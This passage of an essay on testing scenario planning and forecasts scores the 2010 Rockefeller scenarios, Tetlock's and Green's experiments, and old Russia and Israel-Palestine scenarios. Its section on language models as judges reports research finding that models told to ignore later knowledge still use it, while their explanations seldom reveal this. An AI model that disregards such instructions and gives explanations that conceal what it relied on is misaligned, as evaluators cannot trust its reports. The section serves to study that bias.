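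The list of 52 statements also has faults that a second judge would probably have caught. Four of the statements are yearly steps in one Finnish legal requirement for biofuels, so they are neither independent nor really predictions. The researchers checked these four against the Annual Energy Outlook, an American government report, and checked a claim about natural gas in Hong Kong's power stations against coal use in Europe.

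Barbosa and colleagues offered three reasons for the misses. People may prepare for a bad event and so prevent it, the pandemic upset expectations for 2020 to 2022, and some statements came from alternative scenarios in the same article that could not all come true. These reasons are fair, and the pandemic matters especially because 29 of the 52 statements were for 2020, the kind of round year authors like. But the researchers didn't similarly account for how many hits came from luck, and they used no baseline. They acknowledged that they had covered only one journal and one decade, that their software may have missed statements, and that they hadn't assessed the methods or aims behind each forecast. The evidence on governance is thinner still, since they classed only 22 of the 214 statements as political, governmental or legal.

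In an article for the Institute for the Future, the scenario writer Jamais Cascio describes a less formal method he calls "Foresight Forensics". A writer takes an old forecast and asks what it got right and wrong and, above all, why. Cascio tried it on his own 2010 forecast about power in an unstable world. He thought he had been right about the declining legitimacy of states and about unrest organised through social networks. He had been badly wrong in assuming that by 2020 governments would be willing to act on climate change. He found the same mistake across his work, where he had repeatedly hoped that institutions would behave responsibly.

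That is useful for a writer to know, and a table of scores might not have shown it. But it is weak evidence about foresight, because Cascio chose the forecast, interpreted his own wording and knew the outcome. He also had no baseline, and people can nearly always find support for a phrase like "crumbling legitimacy".

Full tests are rare, partly because the people who pay for scenarios usually ask other questions. According to BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation*, a guide for professional evaluators, governments mostly want to know whether an exercise ran efficiently and, increasingly, whether it influenced decisions. Technology forecasts have been checked more. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites earlier studies that found success rates from 14 to about 80 per cent, but those studies covered different fields and periods and didn't share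 a scoring rule. No study seems to have put governance scenarios through the whole procedure. Recent research has focused on whether language models can forecast or judge, which is relevant to only part of the procedure.

### The pandemic scenario of 2010

In May 2010 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, and the consultancy Global Business Network published four scenarios about technology in poorer countries up to 2030. One of them, "Lock Step", begins with a pandemic and became famous during COVID-19. Its fame is a poor reason to choose it for a test, but it illustrates the steps of testing a scenario.

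The title page of Rockefeller Foundation and Global Business Network's *Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development* (2010) gives the date as May 2010, and a press release dated 21 June, which survives as TMCnet's *Technology's Power to Transform the Lives of the Poor* (2010), confirms that the report existed by then. The text needs more careful checking, because Green Prophet's *The Annotated Rockefeller Foundation Lockstep 2010* kept the original credits and date but inserted lines such as "you shall all be treated as numbers". That copy is openly a parody, but someone who sees only a screenshot of one page might not realise it.

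The table scores eleven specific statements from the pandemic passage, leaving aside the year.

| Statement in Lock Step | COVID-19 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New influenza strain from wild geese | A coronavirus | None |
| 8 million deaths in seven months | Under 1 million reported deaths in the first seven months | None |
| Most of the dead are healthy young adults | Most were older people | None |
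| Africa, Southeast Asia and Central America suffer most | Latin America suffered badly, but Africa reported few deaths | Partial |
| Movement of people and goods "screeched to a halt" | Tourism collapsed, but goods trade fell only about 5 per cent in 2020 | Partial |
| Shops and offices stand empty for months | They did in many countries | Full |
| China quarantines all citizens and seals its borders at once | Strict lockdowns in some areas, with borders open to most foreigners until late March | Partial |
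| The US at first only discourages its citizens from flying | It barred many foreign travellers but never stopped domestic flights | Partial |
| Compulsory face masks | Widespread | Full |
| Temperature checks at stations and supermarkets | Widespread | Full |
| Controls "stuck and even intensified" afterwards | Most governments had lifted them by 2023 | None |

That makes three full matches, four partial ones and four misses. Lock Step's pandemic arrives in 2012, about eight years too early. The scenario also leaves out major parts of governments' response to COVID-19, including vaccination programmes, school closures and income support for people who couldn't work.

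The three full matches look less impressive because someone who had copied the measures used in earlier epidemics would have scored as well. San Francisco made masks compulsory in 1918, when many cities also closed public places, and several Asian governments checked people's temperatures during the SARS outbreak of 2003.

The pandemic wasn't a remote possibility either. Four influenza pandemics occurred in the century before the report. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in twenty years is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 per cent. Counting only pandemics as deadly as that of 1918 lowers the chance to about 18 per cent. The chance of one as deadly as COVID-19 falls somewhere between the two.

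The other three scenarios should be tested the same way. Each of the four has a timeline of invented newspaper headlines, six of them dated 2025 or earlier. Scoring all 24 prevents anyone from picking only the accurate ones. One judge who knew the outcomes assigned the scores below, so they only illustrate the method.

| Scenario | Full | Partial | None | Too vague to fail | Matches within two years of the stated date |
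|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock Step | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Clever Together | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Hack Attack | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Smart Scramble | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 of 1 |

Clever Together, a story of close international cooperation, does best of the four on this measure. Its headlines describe the world economy recovering in 2011, the United States and China announcing ambitious emission targets in 2015, and American solar power becoming cheaper than coal by 2020. The two governments announced targets together in November 2014. New solar plants became cheaper than new coal plants some years before 2020, so that match falls outside the two years. Even Smart Scramble, the story of a long depression, has a headline about famine in Ethiopia in 2022. War in Tigray had caused extreme hunger by 2021, though nobody formally declared a famine.

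The main texts contain equally striking matches. In Clever Together, a storm surge in 2014 floods lower Manhattan and the World Trade Center site, as Hurricane Sandy did in October 2012. In Hack Attack, the United States leaves Afghanistan in 2015 and the Taliban retake power, both of which happened in 2021.

The misses are just as clear. Clever Together has a working global cap-and-trade system for carbon and a Global Technology Assessment Office, founded in 2022. In Hack Attack, a bomb kills 13,000 people at the 2012 Olympics. In Smart Scramble, London has lost its immigrants by 2018 and internet access has barely improved since 2010. Barbosa and colleagues record that mobile broadband networks reached 93 per cent of the world's population in 2020. Smart Scramble also has no sudden disaster, which the pandemic directly contradicts.

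Lock Step's most interesting claim about how governments treat technology, which is unrelated to disease, is that nations would build separate internet networks modelled on China's. In 2019 Russia passed a law to let its internet run independently of the rest of the world. The match is partial, since few countries have gone so far, and the claim extended an example China had already set by 2010.

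The authors knew how governments behave in epidemics and used that knowledge well, but the scores give no reason to think they also knew a pandemic was coming. They gave no probabilities, called the scenarios "stories, not forecasts" and asked readers to treat names and dates as stand-ins for types of events. That caveat excuses their errors about the geese and the year 2012, but it also means they can't take credit for predicting the masks.

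Some people who read Lock Step on its own concluded that its authors had planned COVID-19. The same reasoning would imply that they planned Hurricane Sandy and the fall of Kabul, because the report's other scenarios describe similar events. People were already focusing on a single scenario before the pandemic. BillK (2012), in *Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development*, a mailing-list post named after the report, noted that most of the online criticism in 2010 was about the scenario with the controlling government, although the report contained four scenarios.

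### Language models as judges

Language models can score hundreds of claims more quickly and cheaply than people can, but most were trained on text that describes the outcome. When a model trained on accounts of COVID-19 lists the claims in the Lock Step scenario, it may turn a vague line about "tele-presence technologies" into a prediction of the video-calling boom.

Telling a model to ignore everything after 2010 may not stop it from using what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 477 questions from forecasting competitions. Some questions had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers, and the rest had resolved after all the training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023.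 If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups. They did much better on the questions they had probably seen, and the instruction removed only 48 per cent of the gap. For politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to governance, it removed 33 per cent.

To check whether the older questions were simply easier, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always guessing 50 per cent scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. This is good evidence that memory caused the better scores on older questions, though it rests on one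 pair of models.

A tester can't confirm that a model is blind to later events by reading its explanation. Models trained to reason at length gave cleaner explanations, about 99 per cent of which didn't mention later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others.

Researchers are trying other ways to detect or avoid the problem. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), on economic forecasting, describes moving the stated cut-off far into the past, for example to May 2002, to see whether a model obeys it. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) designed a hindsight test similar to Fischhoff and Beyth's. A model estimates how likely an outcome is, then learns the outcome in a separate session and tries to reconstruct its original estimate, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. A tester could run the same test on scenario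 claims before trusting a model to judge them. Jhang warns that the test items are public, so the model may remember them.

A more promising approach is to train models only on text from before the later period. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on text up to a particular year. Each model predicts text less well the further past its cut-off the text was written, which suggests that later text did not leak into its training data. A model whose training text ended before a scenario was published could list the scenario's claims, and perhaps estimate base rates, without hindsight. But each model was trained on only about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than the leading models, so it may interpret a subtle text poorly.

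Ordinary models are better suited to checking whether a claim matches the record, because that task requires knowledge of the outcome anyway. The tester must still hide the text's source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that model judges favour texts with a recent date, and prefer those labelled as an expert's work to those with no known author. Their explanations almost never mention these labels. Removing the labels should help, though a model may still recognise a text as famous as Lock Step.

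The tester should also hide each judge's scores from the other judges. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that language models acting as judges moved their scores towards an earlier score after seeing it. In the case where the researchers tried remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

Two models may not give independent judgments even when they work separately. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essay marking, found that the models agreed with each other much more than with people. High agreement between models can therefore mean that they make the same mistakes, which only a comparison with human judges can reveal.

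*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) compares models' judgements of historical accuracy with people's. On a scale similar to kappa, the majority verdict of the models agreed with that of five people at 0.72, while the people agreed with one another at only 0.56. This is encouraging, but the sample was just 30 texts, and agreement between two majorities tends to be higher than agreement between individuals. Testers who use models to score a large set of scenarios should therefore have people score a random sample too, and publish how often the models and people disagreed.

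## Controlled experiments on scenarios and role-play

Controlled experiments can test whether scenarios and role-play tend to improve people's judgement about the future, as their supporters claim. Experimenters give people a scenario to think through or a role to act out, then compare their judgements with those of people who had neither, or with their own earlier judgements. This gives better evidence of a scenario's effect than grading an old one, because we can't observe what its readers would have believed or done without it. The experiments don't show whether a particular author had foresight.

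### What scenarios do to experts' probabilities

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who complained about consultants' self-promoting anecdotes, also tested their scenario method. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which he asked political experts to imagine many possible futures for the unity of Canada or the Japanese economy. The economics website Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' probabilities initially added up to about 100 per cent, as they should when exactly one of the listed outcomes will happen. The experts then worked through increasingly specific stories, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta considers closer ties with the United States. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

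An expert might start by giving Canada a 75 per cent chance of staying together and a 25 per cent chance of breaking up. The exercise then divides the break-up into four routes. Each one, told as a story with causes, seems about 15 per cent likely, so together they total 60 per cent. The expert has no comparable stories about Canada staying together, so that estimate remains 75 per cent and the total reaches 135 per cent. The forecasters made the same error when asked about an invasion of Poland.

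Dividing every figure by the total makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent again, but it doesn't restore the expert's original estimates. The expert now gives Canada a 56 per cent chance of staying together and a 44 per cent chance of breaking up, up from 25 per cent, despite having learned nothing new about Canada. Since Canada stayed together, the expert's Brier score would have worsened from 0.06 to 0.20.

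Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust all of them. Foxes usually forecast better. But according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining scenarios inflated the foxes' probabilities more than the hedgehogs', and specialists' more than those of well-informed outsiders. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, the hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while the foxes tended to move towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise, much as the expert in the example did by rescaling. The exercises therefore had the least effect on the narrowest thinkers, although consultants recommend scenarios as a remedy for narrow thinking.

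The inflation was also greater when a scenario described change rather than continuity, and when it had more detail. Experts already tend to overestimate the chance of change, so the exercises made that bias worse. The same probably applies to scenarios about governing technology. Someone who has read vivid accounts of a ban, a licensing law and a new agency is likely to overestimate the chance that the government will introduce any of them.

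The evidence that scenarios made the experts inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that scenarios made them less accurate. Their probabilities added up to 158 per cent, which is a mistake whatever happens to Canada. According to Econlib, the experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but the same increases would have seemed insightful if Canada had broken up. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited.

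This problem remains even if scenario planners don't ask anyone for probabilities. A minister who spends money preparing for a scenario has decided that it is likely enough to be worth the cost, so an inflated sense of its likelihood will affect the budget.

Scenarios did help with one problem in grading old forecasts, which is that people misremember what they predicted. When Tetlock had experts imagine alternative histories, their memories of their own forecasts moved part of the way back towards what they had actually said. A tester could likewise write out several ways a period might have gone before scoring a scenario about it. The exercise is easy to overdo, because experts who imagined alternative histories again gave probabilities that totalled well over 100 per cent, and the foxes again made this error most.

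### Studies that report benefits

The management scholar Paul Schoemaker published more favourable results in 1993. He studied confidence ranges, in which a person gives a low and a high figure and says how sure they are that the truth lies between them. People usually make these ranges too narrow, and Schoemaker found that working with scenarios widened them. He argued that scenarios counteract overconfidence by using another bias, the tendency to overrate the likelihood of vivid combinations of events.

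Schoemaker and Tetlock may therefore have seen the same effect and measured it differently. Widening someone's 90 per cent ranges is an improvement if the ranges contain the truth only half the time, but if they already contain it 90 per cent of the time, widening them makes the forecasts less informative and no better calibrated. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by the width of the ranges alone, so the experiment needs real outcomes to compare the ranges with.

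In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported another benefit of scenario planning from an experiment with management students. It improved the quality of the students' decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might approve a project described as having a 70 per cent chance of success but reject the same project when told it has a 30 per cent chance of failure. The result supports the claim that scenarios are useful, but resisting a misleading description of a project doesn't show an ability to foresee what will happen to it. The students also had much less at stake than managers do.

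Short training may prevent the error that Tetlock found. Between 2011 and 2015 he helped to lead a team in a large forecasting tournament on world events. Collins's *Better forecasting* says the team trained its volunteers for less than an hour a year, some in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios. The scenario course taught them to question assumptions, identify the forces driving events and consider the best and worst cases. It also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 per cent. Collins calls the programme a rare success at training people out of their biases. Because the scenario course combined storytelling with arithmetic, we can't tell from its results how much the stories contributed, and most of the benefit may have come from the arithmetic.

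### Role-players against game theorists

Players in a tabletop game make decisions instead of estimating probabilities. Testing whether those decisions resemble the decisions of real institutions requires real conflicts whose outcomes the players don't know. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green built such a test after hearing about a role-play in the electricity industry. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its state-owned generating company. Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies to see how the new market would behave. The result contradicted what the executives believed, so they ignored it. A manager later told Green that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened and that ignoring it had cost the company. One manager's recollection is weak evidence, but it gave Green a claim he could test.

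In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting decisions in real conflicts, using descriptions that he or Armstrong, another forecasting researcher, had disguised. Each description came with three to six possible decisions, including the one the parties had made. Some participants, mostly students, read the material and chose the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, did the same by email. Other students each took one role and negotiated in a group, often for up to an hour, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

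In this first study of six conflicts, the role-plays matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent and people using unaided judgement 28 per cent. Choosing at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time. The game theorists did better than unaided judgement only because of one case, about a drug company's board, in which they scored 84 per cent. Armstrong argued that this case didn't belong in the comparison because the consumers on the other side of the dispute had no one to represent them.

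Other commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on different types of conflict. In response, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped the drug company conflict and added three of the types that game theorists had tried to predict. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision in the resulting eight conflicts.

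| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists press their government for support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners dispute pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker proposes to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steelmaker considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
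| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists' lead disappeared, while the role-players did better than both other groups in all eight conflicts. If role-play were no better than asking game theorists, it would have had a 1 in 256 chance of beating them every time. Experienced game theorists did no better than newer ones, and those who spent longer on a problem did no better than those who answered quickly.

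People using unaided judgement scored well below chance in three of the conflicts, which suggests that they shared a mistaken assumption. Only 5 per cent of them expected the Dutch government to give in to the artists, as it did. Only 29 per cent of the role-plays produced that decision, but 13 of the 14 ended in it or something close.

A single role-play is still only moderate evidence about what an institution will do. If role-plays of a conflict with three possible decisions reach the right one 62 per cent of the time and each of the others 19 per cent, the decision that one role-play produces gains a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 to 1 over each alternative. That is not much higher than the ratio for a scenario team with four hits in ten. Repeating the role-play gives stronger evidence. Green held at least ten for each conflict, and the most common result was right in seven of the eight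 conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. Repetition is also fairly cheap, as Green estimated that ten role-plays would cost as much as about 50 hours of an expert's time, including a week to write the description.

### How far to trust the role-play result

Green's test meets several of the standards set out for grading old scenarios. He knew the chance level, used the same list of options for every group and, in the second study, excluded anyone who correctly identified the real conflict. The most obvious weakness is that the 105 role-plays covered only eight conflicts, so they amount to eight cases, and nobody knows how representative those are. Green also recruited people as he could find them rather than randomly assigning a single pool of people to the methods.

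The researchers had also compiled the options for six of the eight conflicts after they ended. Someone who knows how a dispute ended may hint at the ending when describing it. All the groups read the same description, so this can't explain the role-players' lead unless the hints helped them more than the others. That could happen if, for example, a remark about a chairman's pride meant more to the student playing him.

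In some conflicts, the listed option only roughly matched what had happened. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.25, and for three of the conflicts most of them thought no option fully matched the real decision. The forecasting methods still ranked in the same order. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6 and game theorists' forecasts 4.3, barely above the 4.1 expected from random choices.

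The comparison is also better evidence about game theorists than about game theory. Green had five economics students rate the game theorists' explanations from the first study, and the average score for applying game theory was 2.2 out of 10. Only 21 of the 558 people he wrote to returned any forecasts. A formal model might have done better, but the game theorists had a reason to build one if they thought it would help, because they knew that Green was testing their skills and would publish their names.

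Another possibility is that role-play did well because several people spent up to an hour on each conflict. The game theorists' results are weak evidence against this, since extra time didn't help them. A better check would be to have groups of the same size discuss the conflict for an hour without taking roles.

The journal published the first study alongside a commentary by Armstrong, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. He argued that the design had favoured the game theorists and that role-play's real advantage was probably larger. He was right that game theory's lead over unaided judgement might not be real, but he was not a neutral judge, because he and his colleagues had collected 119 of the study's 158 role-play forecasts. In 2005 Green could find no comparison of such methods apart from his own work and Armstrong's, so a replication by researchers unconnected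 to either would add more than any further analysis of the same eight conflicts.

### From past conflicts to imagined futures

Despite these faults, Green's studies are the closest thing to a controlled test of whether role-play predicts what institutions do. Green could compare the players' choices with real decisions by companies, unions and governments. But none of the eight conflicts was about a parliament or regulator deciding how to control an invention, and a national government was a main party in only two. Role-plays were right 90 per cent of the time about one of these, between Iraq and Syria, and 29 per cent of the time about the other, involving Dutch artists. They were right 59 per cent of the time about the case nearest to technology, in which a steelmaker had to decide whether to invest in expensive new plants.

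The organisers of a game about the future also have to invent the crisis. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI error blacks out four cities, and that role-players would have a 62 per cent chance of correctly predicting parliament's response to such a blackout. The chance that the game gets both right is then about 12 per cent. Green's results apply only to predicting the response. His descriptions also drew on journalists, documentary makers and participants who knew what each dispute was about. But a game set in 2029 can't include the scandal or election that will influence parliament that year.

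Green's players also chose from a short list that contained the real decision. In an open-ended game, players can do anything the organisers allow, including things no real government would consider. That may help generate ideas, but it makes a correct result much harder to achieve and harder to recognise. Organisers who want a forecast could list possible responses beforehand, run the game several times with different people and report how often each response occurred. A single run shows only what one group decided, and the single role-plays in Green's studies were wrong 38 per cent of the time even with a list.

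Senior players may not be essential for forecasting. For the nurses' dispute, Green recruited two groups totaling ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in ninety minutes, but both chose the real outcome when Green asked what would have happened next. Of the 20 student groups, 16 predicted the real outcome. Two expert groups are too few to support a conclusion. Officials may also have other reasons to attend a game, such as getting to know people they will need in a crisis.

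Language models could make these experiments even cheaper to repeat. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann tested whether models could predict how people would play three standard laboratory games from the messages the players exchanged beforehand. Laboratory games have fixed rules and known rewards, so success at predicting them is weak evidence that models can predict what parliaments will do. Repeating Green's test with models would also require conflicts that ended after the models' training data ends, because of the memory problem that Li and colleagues found.

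Models could also help to test written scenarios. Researchers could ask a model for versions of the blackout story that contain the same events but differ in length and detail, and give each version to a different group of readers. If readers of the longest version gave the highest probabilities, that would support Tetlock's finding about detail on a subject closer to AI policy.

### The dispute over experiments

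Many scholars of foresight doubt that experiments suit their subject. In 2021 the journal *Futures & Foresight Science* published a long exchange on how to give the field a stronger scientific basis, with contributions from Schoemaker, Phadnis, Rowland, Spaniol and others. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) argued for experiments in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, noting that researchers have counted 23 ways of building scenarios but tested few of them.

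The main objection is that experiments lack realism. Henry Mintzberg, a management theorist, argued in 1977 that the laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Other critics reject the search for single causes, since a financial crisis or a new law usually has many. George Cairns questioned whether everyone in the field thinks science means looking for relationships between variables.

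Derbyshire and colleagues accept much of this. They start from critical realism, a philosophy which holds that real causes operate only under certain conditions, so they don't always show up as regular patterns. They think scenario planning works this way too, because its effect emerges from the combination of its many steps, the people involved and the organisation around them. They still see value in testing whether a single step has the effect it is supposed to contribute.

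Their case also relies on the difference between direct replication, which repeats an experiment as exactly as possible, and conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with different people, materials or measures. If a cause operates only under certain conditions, one failed repetition is hard to interpret, but a series of varied tests can gradually show where the effect appears. Green's second study was partly a conceptual replication. He changed the set of conflicts, and the game theorists' advantage disappeared while the role-players' remained.

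The realism objection applies most strongly to experiments like Meissner and Wulf's, which used students and had no real decision for comparison. It applies less to Green's, because he compared his laboratory decisions with those of real institutions. Role-playing students matched the real decisions twice as often as game theorists did, so the simplified setting must have kept something important about the real situations.

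Critics who distrust laboratory results because organisations differ so much should also distrust the case histories that gave scenario planning its reputation. If the setting matters that much, Shell's experience in 1972 is weak evidence about a ministry planning for AI in 2026.

The objection to testing separate steps is harder to answer, because a step that achieves nothing alone might matter within the full process. Finding out would require testing the full process. A regulator could randomly choose 20 of 40 grid companies to hold a scenario exercise, then record how all 40 handled the next few disruptions. This would take years, and the companies would have to agree to random selection. The regulator would also have to treat each company, not each participant, as one observation, because colleagues who attended the same exercise are not independent of one another, just as 22 role-plays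 of the same nurses' dispute are not.

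## Old scenarios graded against what happened

Green could check his role-players' decisions as soon as a session ended, because the real conflicts were already over. Scenarios about a country or a technology usually look ten or fifteen years ahead, and few people check them afterward. The researchers who did check skipped parts of the scoring procedure described earlier, but they still found that a scenario may contain the right events and connect them wrongly, an error that a simple count of hits can miss.

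### Right events in the wrong story

Edwin Bacon, a specialist in Russian politics, wrote *Comparing Political Futures* (2012) about the scenarios that scholars publish on countries and regions. He listed 74 such publications and traced their popularity to the early 1990s, when political scientists were embarrassed at having missed the collapse of the Soviet Union and scenario planners claimed to have foreseen it. He also suspected that scholars used scenarios to protect themselves, since someone who offers several futures and calls none of them a prediction can hardly be wrong.

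Bacon had no objection to scenarios inside a company or ministry, where the people who face a problem spend days working out several futures and then agree how to respond to each. Readers of a published article get only the finished stories, often written by one or two experts who won't have to act on them. Bacon also complained that scenarios become "silos". Each one ties a certain pattern of events to a certain ending, and nothing can move from one story to another once they are written.

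His main example was *Alternative Futures for Russia to 2017* (Kuchins 2007), by Andrew Kuchins, a Russia expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It drew on several meetings with eleven other specialists and described three scenarios. In the continuity scenario, Vladimir Putin steps down in 2008, hands power to a chosen successor, and the political system slowly becomes a little more open. In the dictatorship scenario, an assassin kills Putin outside a Moscow cathedral in January 2008, and the railway boss Vladimir Yakunin wins the presidency and disbands parliament. In the democracy scenario, oil falls to about $20 a barrel, the government runs out of money and can no longer govern competently, and liberals win a free election in 2016.

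Bacon noticed that Kuchins had described three events with startling accuracy, but all in scenarios about the end of Putin's regime. The table adds two more events from the same text.

| Event in Kuchins's text | Story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow's former mayor, Yuri Luzhkov, condemned to death for embezzlement after 2009 | Dictatorship | President Medvedev dismissed him in 2010 amid corruption allegations, but he never stood trial |
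| President extends the term of office to seven years | Dictatorship | Russia extended it to six years in 2008 |
| Terrorist attacks return to Moscow by about 2011 | Democracy | Bombers struck the metro in 2010 and Domodedovo airport in 2011 |
| Putin becomes president again in 2012 | Democracy | He did |
| The jailed oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky goes free in 2016 | Democracy | Putin pardoned him in 2013 |

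All of this happened in a Russia that looked most like the continuity story. Putin handed power to a chosen successor in 2008, although it was Dmitri Medvedev and not Sergei Naryshkin, the man Kuchins had named. Kuchins was roughly right about the country's direction at first and about several events, but wrong about which of them would occur together. A tester who scores his claims one at a time will credit him with the mayor and the longer term, at least as partial matches, but one who also scores causes will credit him with neither, because in his story both follow from a murder that didn't happen.

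Kuchins should not get too much credit for the individual events, because his three stories contain dozens of specific claims and many were far off. In the stories, kidnappers behead the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov in 2010, Al Gore wins the White House in a landslide, and the liberal Boris Nemtsov becomes Russia's president in 2016. Kadyrov survived, and a gunman killed Nemtsov near the Kremlin in 2015. Kuchins had warned that some readers might find his details "almost fanciful" and that he meant them as illustrations. Bacon was fair to him, noting that 2017 had not yet arrived.

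The wrong placement causes more trouble for the idea of early indicators. Scenario planners often tell readers that they can watch for early events that belong to one story instead of predicting which story will come true. But an event is a useful indicator only if it is much more likely in one story than in the others.

Suppose that in 2008 a reader gave the continuity story a 70 per cent chance and the other two 15 per cent each. If the mayor's dismissal had a 50 per cent chance under a dictatorship and a 40 per cent chance in the other two stories, news of it should raise the reader's estimate of dictatorship from 15 to about 18 per cent. A reader who had seen the dismissal only in the dictatorship story might conclude that dictatorship had arrived, even though presidents of many kinds dismiss powerful mayors. Scenario writers could prevent this mistake by stating how likely each indicator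 is in each story, but most of them avoid giving probabilities.

Kuchins's signposts were mostly broad trends and did not include the mayor, but one was very good. He expected Russian military spending to stay near 3 per cent of national income and wrote that a rise to 5 per cent or more would signal an important shift in the regime's priorities. It passed 5 per cent in 2016, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The signal was clear because he had given a number and said what it would mean, but it came two years after Russia annexed Crimea, when the shift was already obvious.

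Crimea also exposed the weakest part of the exercise, the conclusions Kuchins drew from all three scenarios. These turned out to matter more than the two most dramatic scenarios, which gave The Moscow Times' *Experts See Democracy, Murder in Crystal Ball* its headline. Kuchins thought Russian foreign policy was very unlikely to take a deeply anti-Western turn, and that Washington and Moscow would probably move closer on security. The Moscow Times' *The Art of Reading Russia's Future* singled out this conclusion for particular attention. He also expected Russia to be very reluctant to expand its influence by military means, and thought the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi would probably improve relations with Georgia. Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, and by 2017 it was under American and European sanctions over Ukraine.

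On Russia's relations with the West, the set can't be defended as covering the range of possible outcomes, because all three scenarios had relations improving and they worsened. Kuchins had opened by warning that observers of Russia repeatedly failed to consider what later happened, and his group discussed the possibility of a failed state before rejecting it. The group seems to have found a hostile Russia harder to take seriously, although it knew that the Kremlin was encouraging anti-American feeling on television.

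### A model with faulty links

If stories connect events too firmly, one remedy is to write the connections down separately so that someone can check them. Fourteen scholars tried this with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in *Five scenarios of the Israel-Palestinian relationship in 2002* (Stein, Barnett and colleagues, 1998). They published their reasoning four years ahead so that hindsight could not change their memory of it.

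The group described each outcome by whether there would be violence, whether the two sides would reach a negotiated agreement, whether the Palestinians would gain territory, and whether they would have an independent state or only autonomy. That gave sixteen possible outcomes. Everyone agreed that the outcomes without violence were unlikely, which left eight. They then ruled out three more, including a deal in which Palestinian leaders accepted a state on the territory they already held. For each of the remaining five, they listed the preconditions. They thought, for example, that a Labor government under Ehud Barak could negotiate a two-state solution if it had a comfortable majority, a secular leadership still ran the Palestinian Authority, and violence had not risen much.

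At the first meeting, most of the group quickly agreed that a two-state solution was the likely outcome. They became much less confident after listing the conditions it required and the events that could upset it. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, judged outcomes more likely after imagining how they could come about. The difference may be that Stein and colleagues also asked what would prevent an outcome, but one group is too little evidence to be sure.

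Barak won the May 1999 election, but his talks with Yasser Arafat at Camp David failed in July 2000. A Palestinian uprising began that September, and in 2002 Israeli troops reoccupied most of the cities of the West Bank. The closest of the five scenarios had no agreement, no new territory and continued autonomy, which the group had thought could last until 2002. However, it assumed that violence would not grow into constant attacks inside Israel that created pressure to retake territory, but something close to that happened. The group was right that the period would be violent, which many supporters of the peace process would have disputed in 1998.

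Donald Sylvan, one of the fourteen, then worked with colleagues to turn the group's reasoning into a computer model made of if-then rules. *Forecasting Israeli-Palestinian relations* (2004) reports four tests of the model with "relatively solid" results. The model generally compared well with other forecasts, and Labor's return to power and the change in Jordan's behaviour after King Hussein died gave it further support. An outside check would be stronger evidence, since the people who built the model also tested it, but few scenario writers have allowed any test.

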